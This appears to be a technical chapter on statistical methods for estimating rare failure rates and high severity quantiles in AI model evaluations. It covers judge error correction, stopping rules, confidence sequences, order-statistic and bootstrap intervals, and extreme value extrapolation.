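Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.01%, and a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable responses. In a million responses, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 acceptable responses, so 92% of its flags are false. In total, it flags 0.109% of responses, with a 95% interval from 0.103% to 0.116%. More responses would narrow this interval, but around a value eleven times the true rate.

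On a test set with equal numbers of failures and acceptable responses, 99.9% of the same judge's flags would be correct. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, also calculates the share of correct flags at assumed failure rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the unfavourable end of the confidence interval for each error rate.

A standard correction, published by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen in 1978, removes the bias. Let q be the share of responses flagged, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. If θ is the failure rate, then q = θs + (1 − θ)f. Solving for θ gives the form in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

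θ = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example this is (0.109% − 0.1%)/0.899, or 0.01%.

The evaluator has to estimate s and f from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected accuracy. Rewritten for failures, with m₀ acceptable and m₁ failing responses in the human-labelled set, it is

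[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

For rare failures, the middle term dominates unless m₀ is very large. If people label 10,000 acceptable responses, the standard error of f is 0.032%, three times the failure rate. If q equals its expected value, the corrected estimate is negative 42% of the time.

Reducing this error to a quarter of the true rate would take about 2 million human labels. People could achieve the same precision by labelling 160,000 random responses, among which they would find about 16 failures. When false flags outnumber real failures, measuring the judge's accuracy therefore takes more labels than doing without the judge. Having people review the 1,090 flagged responses would take less labelling. They would confirm about 90 failures, and the evaluator would then need to estimate only the share of failures that the judge misses.

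*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same variance terms in a test of whether a failure rate is below a limit. In its main illustration, the limit is 25% and people label 100 responses. Even there, every practical method did worse than one that knew the judge's true error rates. The judge in the example above would falsely flag none of 100 acceptable responses 90% of the time, and in those cases the formula would treat f as exactly zero.

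Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking s − f, known as Youden's J, because the variance grows as 1/J² when the judge is weak. A high J is not enough when failures are rare, since the correction in the example is nearly useless even though J is 0.899.

Fiedler also found that a judge's accuracy can depend on the model it is judging. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Small differences in accuracy matter when failures are rare. If a new model's responses raised f from 0.1% to 0.12%, an evaluator who reused the old value would estimate a failure rate of 0.032%, three times the true rate.

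Grouped data and judge errors often occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles both by resampling whole papers 10,000 times and redrawing the judge's error rates each time. This method requires a labelled set in which the judge has made some errors of each kind, because an observed error rate of zero stays zero in every redraw.

### Missed failures and clean results

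If a test produces no flags, there are no false flags to correct for, but the judge may have missed some failures. The test bounds only the rate of failures that the judge would catch, so the rule-of-three upper bound on the overall failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(ns), where n is the number of prompts and s is the fraction of failures the judge catches.

Uncertainty about s weakens the bound further. Suppose the judge caught 18 of 20 known failures. The lower limit for s, at 97.5% confidence, is 68%. If the judge then flags none of 1,000 responses, the rate of failures the judge can catch is below 0.37%, also at 97.5% confidence. Dividing 0.37% by 68% gives an upper bound of 0.54% on the failure rate. The two error allowances add up to 5%, so the bound has at least 95% confidence, but it is nearly twice the 0.30% that a perfect judge would give. It also assumes that the 20 known failures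 are typical of those the model would produce.

If a judge may miss every failure, a result of zero flagged failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Taken at face value, the gate's result puts the rate of faulty conversations below about 3%. But the gate missed all 23 defects, so its sensitivity s may be zero, in which case 3/(ns) has no upper limit.

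The clean result came from a design error in the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. It ignored the notes a language model wrote about suspected problems, which appeared in 125 of 220 conversations in a related set. Planting a few failures would have revealed the error before anyone relied on the result.

### Stopping when the result looks right

An evaluator who tests until the first failure does not fix the number of responses in advance. Suppose the first failure comes at response 1,000. The upper limit of the 95% interval is then 0.37%, the failure rate at which 999 responses would have a 2.5% chance of containing no failures. If the evaluator had planned 1,000 responses and found 1 failure, the upper limit would be 0.56%. The lower limit is 0.0025% in both cases. The usual exact interval is still valid when testing stops at the first failure, but it is wider than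 necessary.

If sampling stops at the first failure, one divided by the number of responses overestimates the failure rate on average. Its average is −p ln(p)/(1 − p), where p is the true rate. When p is 0.1%, the average is 0.69%, about seven times the true rate, because early failures produce very large estimates.

Coverage falls when evaluators extend a test because they dislike the result. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, they can plan to collect 299 responses and pass the model if none fail, or collect 473 and pass it if at most one fails. Suppose they start with 299, extend to 473 if any fail, and, if the model still hasn't passed, extend to 628 allowing two failures and then to 773 allowing three. Each test on its own has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is 1%. Together they pass it about 11% of the time, and further extensions would raise this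 figure.

A confidence sequence avoids the problem by giving a new interval after each response. With 95% probability, *all* of these intervals contain the true value, so the evaluator may look at any time and stop for any reason. Hsu and Shekhar construct such sequences from imaginary bets in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). For each candidate rate, the evaluator starts with one unit of money and places bets that would be fair if that rate were true. If it is true and the evaluator never borrows, the chance of ever having 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore reject any candidate rate once its bets bring the total to 20 units, no matter how often they check.

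Suppose the evaluator always bets everything on the next response being acceptable. For a candidate rate p, the money after n clean responses is (1 − p)^(−n), which reaches 20 exactly when p equals the rule-of-three bound. So while there are no failures, the evaluator can check after every response without loosening the bound. But the evaluator loses all the money at the first failure, and the bound can't improve after that.

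A more cautious bet multiplies the money by (1 − p/2)/(1 − p) after a clean response and halves it after a failure. After 1,000 responses, the upper bound is 0.60% with no failures and 0.73% with one, compared with 0.30% and 0.47% for a test of fixed size. These bounds are higher, but the evaluator can continue after a failure without losing the guarantee.

Simpler constructions are much too wide for rare failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns tests of explanations of how models work internally, gives the margin

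√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

and δ is the total error allowance. The δₙ add up to δ over all n, which is why the guarantee holds at every step. For δ = 5% and 1,000 responses, the margin is 9.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 2.4 billion responses.

### Intervals that shrink to nothing

This margin is wide because it depends only on the range of possible outcomes, from 0 to 1, and not on how much the observed outcomes vary. This also keeps it from collapsing when all the observed outcomes are the same, as more common intervals can. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang and colleagues used simulated data to compare several intervals for the average difference between two models' scores. When every observed difference was zero, the ordinary bootstrap and Student's t intervals could collapse to the single point zero. The bootstrap can only resample zeros,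 and the t interval, like the Wald interval after a test with no failures, has no width because its standard error is estimated as zero. An evaluator who stops testing once the interval is narrow enough would then stop immediately.

Two other methods gave intervals with nonzero width: a range-based interval from Hoeffding's inequality and an empirical Bernstein interval, which uses the observed variance but adds a term for the range. Neither is a good choice for a simple failure count. After 1,000 independent responses with no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 3.9% from Hoeffding's inequality and 0.86% from the empirical Bernstein method, compared with 0.30% from the binomial distribution.

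Severity scores are not binomially distributed, but Zhang and colleagues show how to limit the average score difference between two models by using a binomial bound on the chance that their responses differ. If the models give identical responses to one prompt in 64 independent pairs of samples, the upper end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that chance is 5.6%. Scores run from 1 to 10 and so differ by at most 9 points, which limits the average difference to 9 × 5.6%, or 0.50 points. Reducing that limit to 0.05 points would take 663 identical pairs. These intervals require a fixed number of samples and are not confidence sequences.

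### Different prompts in deployment

Even a perfect test bounds the failure rate only for the population its prompts came from. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of prompt and never on any other. If that kind makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts but half of the prompts in deployment, a test of 1,000 prompts will have no failures 99% of the time. The resulting upper bound of 0.30% is correct for the test population, but the failure rate in deployment is 50%. Kaur uses this example to show that a test with no failures does not bound the deployment failure rate unless we make an assumption that links the two populations.

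One such assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in deployment as in testing. Each kind then contributes at most w times as much to the deployment failure rate as to the test failure rate, so the overall deployment rate is at most w times the test rate. With w = 10, a bound of 0.30% on the test rate becomes a bound of 3% on the deployment rate. Evaluators who know how common each kind is in testing and deployment can reweight their results instead of assuming the worst case.

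Kaur's measurements suggest that the populations can differ considerably. On a measure of shared wording, prompts within a safety benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18, but their similarity to 9,089 real user queries was only 0.057. But those queries came from ordinary use, and a benchmark of harmful requests may resemble real attacks more closely. Attackers also choose their prompts after the test and look for kinds it left out, so no value of w is safe to assume for them.

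## Intervals for a high quantile inside the range of the data

The share of the model's responses that score above a severity threshold t, plotted against t, is a falling curve. A failure rate is the value of this curve at a fixed threshold. A high quantile is the threshold at which the curve falls to a given share, such as 1% for the 99th percentile.

Confidence intervals for rates and quantiles correspond in the same way. For a fixed threshold, the Clopper-Pearson interval contains every rate that a test based on the number of scores above the threshold does not reject. To get an interval for the 99th percentile, the evaluator can fix the rate at 1%, apply the same test to every threshold, and keep the thresholds it does not reject. With 1,000 responses, the test accepts a rate of 1% when between 4 and 17 scores lie above the threshold, so the interval runs from the 18th largest score to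 the 4th largest.

### Limits from ranked scores

The limits are order statistics, observations identified by their rank in the sorted sample. Let Y_j be the jth largest of n independent scores, q the true quantile at level u, and K the number of scores above q. If the scores have a continuous distribution, each exceeds q with probability 1 − u, so K has a binomial distribution whatever the shape of the severity curve. Y_j is above q exactly when K is at least j. For ranks r < s this gives

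P(Y_s ≤ q ≤ Y_r) = P(r ≤ K ≤ s − 1).

For the 99th percentile and 1,000 scores, K averages 10. The true quantile lies above the 4th largest score only if K is 3 or less, which happens in 1.0% of tests. It lies above the 5th largest in 2.9% of tests, slightly more than the 2.5% that an equal-tailed 95% interval allows on each side. It lies below the 17th largest in 2.6% of tests and below the 18th in 1.4%. The interval from the 18th largest score to the 4th therefore has 97.6% coverage. Starting at the 17th instead gives 96.4% coverage but barely exceeds the 2.5% limit on the lower side.

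Statisticians call the interval distribution-free because these percentages are the same for every continuous distribution. The textbook chapter *Distribution-Free Statistical Intervals* uses the term only for procedures whose coverage does not depend on the distribution. Other nonparametric methods can be constructed without knowing the distribution, but their coverage depends on it.

Suppose severity follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, which has a very long tail. The chance of a score above x is then 1/x² for any x above 1, so the 99th percentile is 10. The 17th largest of 1,000 scores lies near the value that 1.7% of scores exceed, which is 1/√0.017, or 7.7. The 4th largest lies near 1/√0.004, or 15.8. The interval between them extends about 2.3 below the true 99th percentile and 5.8 above it.

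This asymmetry arises mostly because scores thin out towards the top, so adjacent scores are further apart there. The ranks contribute little, since 17 and 4 are almost equally far from the expected 10. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same ranks would give limits near 0.983 and 0.996 around a true value of 0.990, and the lower arm would be slightly longer. For exponential scores with mean 1, the limits would be near 4.07 and 5.52 around a true value of 4.61. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the skewness, because the gaps between the observed scores already reflect it.

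Engineers use the same intervals to certify equipment. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* calls a system safe, at a stated confidence, if the whole interval for a chosen quantile lies within the system's technical limits. With 100 runs, its interval for the 90th percentile runs from the 85th smallest value to the 97th and has 95.2% coverage. The true percentile is above this interval in 0.8% of tests and below it in 4.0%, so most errors are on the cautious side.

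### When no finite upper limit exists

Without further assumptions, the largest observed score is the highest finite upper limit for the quantile. It is too low when all n scores fall below the true quantile, which happens with probability u^n. It is therefore a valid one-sided 95% upper bound only if u^n is at most 5%, the same condition that sets the sample size for a test with no failures.

| Quantile | Scores needed for a one-sided 95% upper bound | Scores needed for an equal-tailed 95% interval |
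|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 59 | 72 |
| 99th percentile | 299 | 368 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2,995 | 3,688 |

Lehmann and Paromau list 59 and 299 scores as the minimum for two-sided intervals as well, because they allow nearly all of the permitted error to fall on one side. With 299 scores, such an interval for the 99th percentile runs from the 11th largest score to the largest, and when it misses, the true percentile is almost always above it.

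The bound can be imprecise even when the evaluator has the minimum number of scores. With 299 Pareto scores, the bound on the 99th percentile is the largest score, which has a median of 21 when the true value is 10, and exceeds 76 in one test in twenty. With 1,000 scores, the evaluator can use the 5th largest, which lies near 14. However, 1,000 scores are too few to bound the 99.9th percentile, because the largest score falls below it 37% of the time.

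When the sample is too small, *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (Jang and Candès, 2023) sets the upper limit to infinity. If the score has a known maximum, *Fractional order statistic approximation for nonparametric conditional quantile inference* (Goldman and Kaplan, 2016) suggests using that maximum in place of the missing order statistic. On a scale from 1 to 10, an upper limit of 10 is always valid, but it cannot help an evaluator show that the 99.9th percentile is below 8. Showing this takes at least 2,995 scores, or an assumption about the shape of the tail beyond the data.

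### Shorter intervals from the same ranks

An evaluator can look for the pair of ranks that gives the shortest interval with at least 95% coverage. For 1,000 Pareto scores, the interval from the 18th to the 5th largest score has typical limits of 7.5 and 14.1. It is about 18% shorter than the interval from the 17th to the 4th and covers the true quantile in 95.7% of tests. As with the mean severity of five outputs, the interval is shorter because its upper limit is lower, so the true quantile lies above it more often, in 2.9% of tests instead of 1.0%.

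Choosing the ranks after seeing the scores weakens the guarantee. *Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles*, a statistician's blog post, describes a software package that tries every pair with sufficient coverage and reports the shortest interval. In this example, the shortest interval always comes from one of three pairs: the 16th and 2nd, the 17th and 4th, or the 18th and 5th. All three intervals contain the true quantile only when K is between 5 and 15, which happens in 92.3% of tests. The reported interval is therefore guaranteed to have at least 92.3% coverage, whereas each pair would have at least 95% if chosen in advance.

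Interpolation is a better way to remove the excess coverage. The upper limit should miss in 2.5% of tests, but the 4th largest score misses in 1.0% and the 5th in 2.9%. A point about 85% of the way from the 4th to the 5th misses in close to 2.5%. In the Pareto example, the interpolated interval runs from roughly 7.7 to 14.4. Alan Hutson proposed this method in 1999 in *Calculating nonparametric confidence intervals for quantiles using fractional order statistics*. Goldman and Kaplan later proved that its coverage error is of order 1/n for smooth distributions. At any sample size, the coverage of an interpolated limit lies between the coverages of the two order statistics around it, so the error cannot be large when those two coverages are close.

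The blog post tested a related interpolation method, which Nyblom published in 1992, on the 80th percentile with samples of 25 normally distributed values. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true percentile in 97.9% of simulations without interpolation and 95.0% with it. The post also found that software packages gave different "exact" intervals. In another test, one package's nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time, and its maintainer later corrected the code.

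### Intervals that need the density of the tail

The usual large-sample interval for a quantile is symmetric. With q̂ as the estimated quantile and f as the probability density of the scores, it is

q̂ ± 1.96 √(u(1 − u)/n) / f(q).

The square root is the standard error of the share of scores below a fixed threshold. The density is the rate at which that share changes as the threshold moves, so dividing by it converts an error in the share into an error in severity. In the Pareto example, the square root is 0.31 percentage points and the density at 10 is 0.002, so the standard error is 1.57. An estimate of 10 would give an interval from 6.9 to 13.1.

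This interval would work quite well if the evaluator knew the shape of the tail. For a Pareto distribution with a known exponent of 2, it runs from 0.69 to 1.31 times the estimate, covers the true quantile in about 95% of tests and is on average about a third shorter than the interval from the 17th to the 4th largest score. But the evaluator usually has to estimate the density, and only about 4 of the 1,000 scores lie between 9 and 11. An estimate based on so few scores can easily be wrong by half, which makes the length of the interval wrong by a similar factor.

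Prendergast and Staudte (2015), in *Exploiting the Quantile Optimality Ratio to Obtain Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles*, try to improve this step by choosing a better window width for the density estimate. The estimate averages over a window around the quantile, which blurs the curve if it is too wide and contains too few scores if it is too narrow. They show that the best width depends on the shape of the distribution, but that a width chosen for one skewed distribution often suits others. With 400 observations from lognormal, exponential and Pareto distributions, their better choices of width gave satisfactory coverage for quantiles between the 5th and 95th percentiles. With 50 observations, coverage near the ends of that range could be very poor. They did not test the 99th percentile, where the density is even harder to estimate.

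Goldman and Kaplan compared the methods on 10,000 simulated samples per setting. In three settings, they estimated the 3.7th percentile from 99 observations. The distributions in these settings are symmetric, so the results also apply to the 96.3rd percentile, with the two sides swapped. One of them, the Cauchy, has an even longer tail than the Pareto example. In the fourth setting, they estimated the median from 25 observations of an exponential distribution, which is skewed. Each cell gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval, followed by its median length.

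| Distribution and quantile | Interpolated order statistics | Density-based | Symmetric bootstrap t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, 96.3rd percentile | 95.0%, 39.4 | 78.4%, 18.9 | 96.1%, 48.8 |
| Normal, 96.3rd percentile | 95.1%, 1.02 | 92.5%, 0.83 | 95.0%, 1.20 |
| Uniform, 96.3rd percentile | 95.1%, 0.07 | 99.0%, 0.12 | 92.4%, 0.08 |
| Exponential, median | 95.3%, 0.79 | 92.4%, 0.75 | 94.1%, 0.93 |

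For the Cauchy distribution, the density-based interval is half as long as the order-statistic interval but misses the true quantile more than four times as often. If high values are the harmful ones, the density-based interval lies entirely below the true quantile in 13.4% of tests and entirely above it in 8.2%, compared with 2.8% and 2.2% for the order-statistic interval. Even for the exponential median, the density-based interval is too low in 5.6% of tests and too high in 2.0%. The bootstrap t interval avoids severe undercoverage but is longer than the order-statistic interval in all four settings.

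### Why the ordinary bootstrap is too low

The percentile bootstrap looks simpler because it doesn't require a density estimate. *Estimation of quantiles* (Kisielińska, 2024) points out that resampling is unnecessary when the estimate is a single order statistic, because the ranks of the interval's limits are known in advance.

For 1,000 scores, the usual estimate of the 99th percentile is the 11th largest score, and the bootstrap limits are the 19th and the 6th largest. By the binomial formula, this interval has 92.7% coverage for every continuous distribution. The true quantile is below the interval in 0.7% of tests and above it in 6.6%, more than twice the nominal 2.5%, so an evaluator who relied on the bootstrap interval would understate the worst 1% of responses too often. In the Pareto example, the bootstrap upper limit is typically 12.9, compared with 14.4 for the interpolated interval.

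Drawing more resamples cannot correct this, because it only brings the result closer to the same two ranks. A larger test helps, but slowly. Falk and Kaufmann (1991), in *Coverage Probabilities of Bootstrap-Confidence Intervals for Quantiles*, found that the coverage error of bootstrap intervals for quantiles is of order 1/√n, whereas the error with interpolated order statistics is of order 1/n.

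In very small samples the bootstrap is also limited because no resample can contain a score above the observed maximum. Lehmann and Paromau therefore used a version that extrapolates slightly beyond the data, and tested it on samples of 10 to 50 results from repeated training runs of machine-learning models. It produced intervals even when the sample was too small for an order-statistic interval, but coverage then fell to around 85%. They still consider it a practical fallback. For a safety limit, however, having no upper bound is more useful than having one that fails three times as often as claimed, because the evaluator then knows to collect more data.

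Bootstrap intervals can also fail in the middle of a distribution. *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* (2024) compared intervals for the median over a family of distributions. Only the distribution-free interval kept 95% coverage for every distribution and sample size, but the bootstrap and a related method based on subsamples did not.

### Judges that use few distinct scores

Many judges give whole-number scores, so hundreds of responses can share the same value. The order-statistic interval remains valid, and Jang and Candès show that ties can only raise its coverage, provided the interval includes its endpoints. With ties, the share of responses at or below the true 99th percentile may be more than 99%, and the share at or above it may be more than 1%. Both make the interval less likely to miss the true percentile.

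Suppose a judge scores 1,000 responses from 1 to 10, with 3 scores of 10, 25 scores of 9 and the rest lower. The 4th and the 17th largest scores are both 9, so the interval is the single point 9. The data justify this zero width, unlike that of the Wald interval after a test with no failures. For the 99th percentile to be 10, more than 1% of all responses would have to score 10, and a rate that high would produce 3 or fewer such scores in at most 1.0% of tests. For it to be 8 or lower, at most 1% of all responses could score 9 or more, but 28 of the 1,000 responses in the test did.

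The result is certain but coarse. Two nearly identical models can have 99th percentiles a whole point apart, because the percentile jumps from 8 to 9 if the share of responses scoring 9 or more rises from 0.9% to 1.1%. The failure rates at each score are more informative. In the example, 0.3% of responses score 10, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.06% to 0.87%, and 2.8% score at least 9.

Ties at the top of the scale can hide how bad the worst cases are. In Jang and Candès's data on Californian house prices, all values above $500,000 appear as $500,001. Around one university, both limits of the interval for the median price were $500,001. That is correct for the recorded values, but the true median could be far higher. Similarly, if more than 1% of responses receive a judge's maximum score, the 99th percentile is that maximum, even if some of those responses are much worse than others.

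Scores that take only ten values have no density, so methods that need one have no sound basis here. Even a smooth underlying distribution is hard to recover when scores are only available in groups. *Confidence Intervals for Quantiles from Histograms and Other Grouped Data* (2017) tested several methods that estimate the density from grouped data. In one setting, their nominal 95% intervals for the 10th percentile of a lognormal distribution had coverage between 77% and 85%. A method that also used the average value within each group had 97% coverage.

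Some judges produce a continuous score from the probabilities they assign to words. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) asked a language model whether a response was safe or unsafe, and scored the response by dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the sum of the two probabilities. It avoided Llama Guard, a family of models trained to detect unsafe content, because Llama Guard's scores cluster at the extremes. A judge with a continuous score may therefore still be unable to distinguish bad responses from the worst ones.

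### Adding cheap labels to expensive ones

QuEst is a method for estimating quantiles, and averages over part of a distribution, when accurate scores are expensive. The evaluator has n responses scored by both an expensive and a cheap judge, and N more scored only by the cheap one. The estimate is

Q(expensive, n) + λ[Q(cheap, N) − Q(cheap, n)],

where Q is the quantity of interest calculated from the scores in brackets. The last two terms measure how far the small sample differs from the large one according to the cheap judge. If the small sample happens to contain unusually mild responses, both judges should give it low scores, and the correction raises the estimate. A constant bias in the cheap judge cancels.

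The method chooses the weight λ to minimise the estimated variance. If ρ is the correlation between the expensive and cheap estimates from the same n responses, the variance falls to a share of

1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)

of what the expensive scores alone would give. With 100 expensive scores and 2,000 additional cheap ones, a correlation of 0.8 shortens the interval by 38%, but a correlation of 0.5 shortens it by only 13%. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it is always symmetric.

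Deng and colleagues tested QuEst on eight small chatbots, using prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used it to estimate the average toxicity of the worst 25% of each chatbot's responses, with Llama 3.1 70B as the expensive judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the cheap one. Over 1,000 repetitions, QuEst had a lower error than an estimate from the expensive scores alone for the chatbot they examined in detail. It also ranked the eight chatbots more accurately, and the gains were generally larger where the two judges agreed more closely.

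These results measure the accuracy of the estimates, while other experiments measured interval length. For the average of the highest 20% of gene-expression measurements, QuEst roughly halved the interval length with only 100 accurate measurements, and coverage stayed at the nominal level. In a test of news summaries with 100 expensive and 10,000 cheap labels, the box formed by the intervals for three quality scores had 34% less volume, which corresponds to intervals about 13% shorter. For a single quantile, the 75th percentile, QuEst's intervals were about as long as those from prediction-powered inference, the method it extends.

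QuEst assumes that both sets of responses come from the same distribution and that n is large enough for the normal approximation. For a single quantile, it also assumes that the scores have a smooth, positive density at that quantile, which whole-number scores do not have. In the toxicity test, the larger model's scores counted as the truth, so the reported errors exclude any mistakes that model made.

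The worst 25% is also much easier to estimate than the 99th percentile. A sample of 100 expensive scores contains on average 25 from the worst quarter but only one from the worst 1%, and 37% of such samples contain none from the worst 1%. Cheap scores can show which responses are likely to be severe, but with so few expensive scores in the tail, the evaluator can hardly check whether the two judges agree there.

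## Intervals for quantiles beyond the data

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 severity scores and wants to know the score that only one response in 100,000 exceeds. Order statistics give no useful upper limit, because a distribution-free 95% upper bound would need about 300,000 scores. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) describes the same problem in conformal prediction, a method that puts a range around the predictions of any machine-learning model. The range becomes infinitely wide when the required confidence is too high for the amount of data. The paper gets finite ranges by using extreme value theory to extend the observed tail of a distribution past the largest observation. This works only if the tail beyond the data follows the same pattern as the observed tail.

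### Exceedances and the tail index

Extreme value theory uses only the exceedances, the scores above a high threshold u. For most common continuous distributions, the amount by which scores exceed u follows nearly the same family of curves once u is high enough. Bobbia, Dombry and Varron (2019), in *The coupling method in extreme value theory*, give this result, which dates from the 1970s. The family is the generalized Pareto distribution,

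P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and far out in it an event ten times rarer has a score 10^ξ times higher. For ξ = 0.5 that is a factor of 3.2. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and each tenfold drop in probability adds the same amount, 2.3σ, to the score. If ξ is negative, the scores have a maximum, which lies σ/|ξ| above the threshold. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't produce a positive tail index, so the heavy-tail formulas below suit unbounded measures, such as money lost.

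For a heavy tail, the ratio of an exceedance to the threshold approximately follows a Pareto distribution, and the logarithm of that ratio is exponential with mean ξ. The Hill estimator is therefore just an average. With Y_j as the jth largest score and Y_(k+1) as the threshold,

ξ̂ = [ln(Y_1/Y_(k+1)) + … + ln(Y_k/Y_(k+1))] / k.

Its standard error is about ξ/√k. Weissman's formula then extrapolates. A share k/n of the scores lies above the threshold, and a quantile that a share p exceeds is k/(np) times rarer, so the estimate is

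q̂ = Y_(k+1) × (k/(np))^ξ̂.

In the opening example, let the evaluator use the 100 largest scores and find ξ̂ = 0.5. The target is 1,000 times rarer than the threshold, so the estimate is 1,000^0.5, or 31.6, times the threshold. The error in ξ̂ enters through the exponent. The standard error of ln q̂ is about

ξ̂ ln(k/(np))/√k = 0.5 × 6.91/10 = 0.345,

and 1.96 times this is 0.677. A symmetric 95% interval runs from 1 − 0.677 to 1 + 0.677 times the estimate, or 0.32 to 1.68. On the logarithmic scale the interval runs from e^(−0.677) to e^(0.677) times the estimate, or 0.51 to 1.97. It is 8% longer, as log-scale intervals of equal half-width always are, and both its limits are higher.

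The log-scale and symmetric intervals differ more for longer extrapolations. For a score that one response in 10 million exceeds, the log-scale interval runs from 0.32 to 3.09 times the estimate, while the symmetric interval has a negative lower limit. Bobbia and colleagues show that the estimate is reliable only if ln(k/(np)) is small compared with √k. The ratio of ln(k/(np)) to √k is 0.69 in the main example and 1.15 for one in 10 million, so neither is comfortably small.

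### Four ways to build the interval

The symmetric interval comes from the delta method, which replaces the curve linking the parameters to the quantile with its tangent at the estimate. Albert, in *Control of the estimation error on extreme quantiles*, gives the formula for a three-parameter model and notes that the estimates are approximately normal only if the tail index is above −0.5. The method assumes that the estimates are normal and that the curve is nearly straight over the range of their errors, so the interval's two arms are always equal. The second assumption fails when the quantile depends on 1,000 raised to the power of the tail index.

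For heavy tails, the log-scale interval does not need the second assumption, because ln q̂ is a linear function of ξ̂. Its asymmetry comes entirely from converting the limits back to the original scale. The interval still assumes that ξ̂ is normally distributed with a known standard error, which is inaccurate for small k.

Profile likelihood doesn't need that assumption either. For each candidate quantile, the evaluator finds the remaining parameters that make the data most probable, and keeps the candidate if the resulting log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. The cutoff is half of 3.84, the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The interval's two arms differ in length because a tail much heavier than the estimate often fits the data better than one that is lighter by the same amount. The method relies on the tail model and on the chi-squared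 approximation. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) applies this method and a more accurate version to daily rainfall above 27 mm at Maiquetía in Venezuela.

The last approach is simulation. The evaluator draws many values of the parameters from a normal distribution centered on their estimates, computes the quantile for each draw, and uses the middle 95% of the computed quantiles as the interval. This interval is asymmetric because the quantile is a nonlinear function of the parameters. If ξ is the only parameter drawn, the limits are exactly those of the log-scale interval, because an increasing function maps each percentile of its input to the same percentile of its output. A parametric bootstrap instead draws new samples from the fitted tail and re-estimates ξ each time, so its interval also reflects the skewness of ξ̂.

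The table compares the methods in the main example, for scores that exactly follow a Pareto distribution above the threshold. The limits are given as multiples of the estimate. The figures leave out the error in the threshold, and including it would change the miss rates by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

| Method | Limits | Length | True quantile above the interval | True quantile below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
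| Delta method | 0.32 to 1.68 | 1.35 | 8.6% | 0% |
| Log scale | 0.51 to 1.97 | 1.46 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Parametric bootstrap, percentile | 0.53 to 2.03 | 1.51 | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Profile likelihood | 0.55 to 2.17 | 1.62 | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The delta-method interval is the shortest only because it covers the true quantile in just 91% of tests. To reach 95%, it would have to extend 0.87 times the estimate on each side, for a total length of 1.73 times the estimate. A log-scale interval with 95% coverage has length 1.50, and the profile-likelihood interval, which already has that coverage, has length 1.62. Both asymmetric intervals are therefore shorter than the symmetric one, and the profile-likelihood interval is also too low almost as often as it is too high.

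The log-scale interval still misses mostly on the dangerous side because it starts from a symmetric interval for the tail index. *Assessing confidence intervals for the tail index by Edgeworth expansions* (Haeusler and Segers, 2007) compared the symmetric interval with three asymmetric ones, using 100,000 simulated samples of 500 observations. For exact Pareto data, the likelihood-ratio interval's coverage was close to its nominal level, and a further small correction improved it slightly. The symmetric interval was the least reliable of the four.

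### Small samples of block maxima

Many studies of extremes use block maxima instead of exceedances. They divide the data into blocks, such as years, and keep the largest value in each. These maxima approximately follow the generalized extreme value distribution, which has the same tail index.

Bolívar, Díaz-Francés and colleagues (2010), in *Profile Likelihood Intervals for Quantiles in Extreme Value Distributions*, simulated 10,000 samples of 25, 50 and 100 maxima for each of several tail indices from −0.5 to 0.5. They drew the maxima from the generalized extreme value distribution, so the results include sampling error but no error from the approximation. The table gives their results for the 99th percentile of the maxima when the tail index is 0.2.

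| Maxima | Profile likelihood: coverage | Interval too low | Too high | Symmetric: coverage | Interval too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 83.8% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 91.6% | 8.5% | 0% |

None of the 30,000 symmetric intervals lay above the true quantile. Profile likelihood intervals lay below it only slightly more often than above it. The profile likelihood method did less well for tails with a maximum. With 25 observations and a tail index of −0.5, the fitting ran into numerical problems in about 5% of samples.

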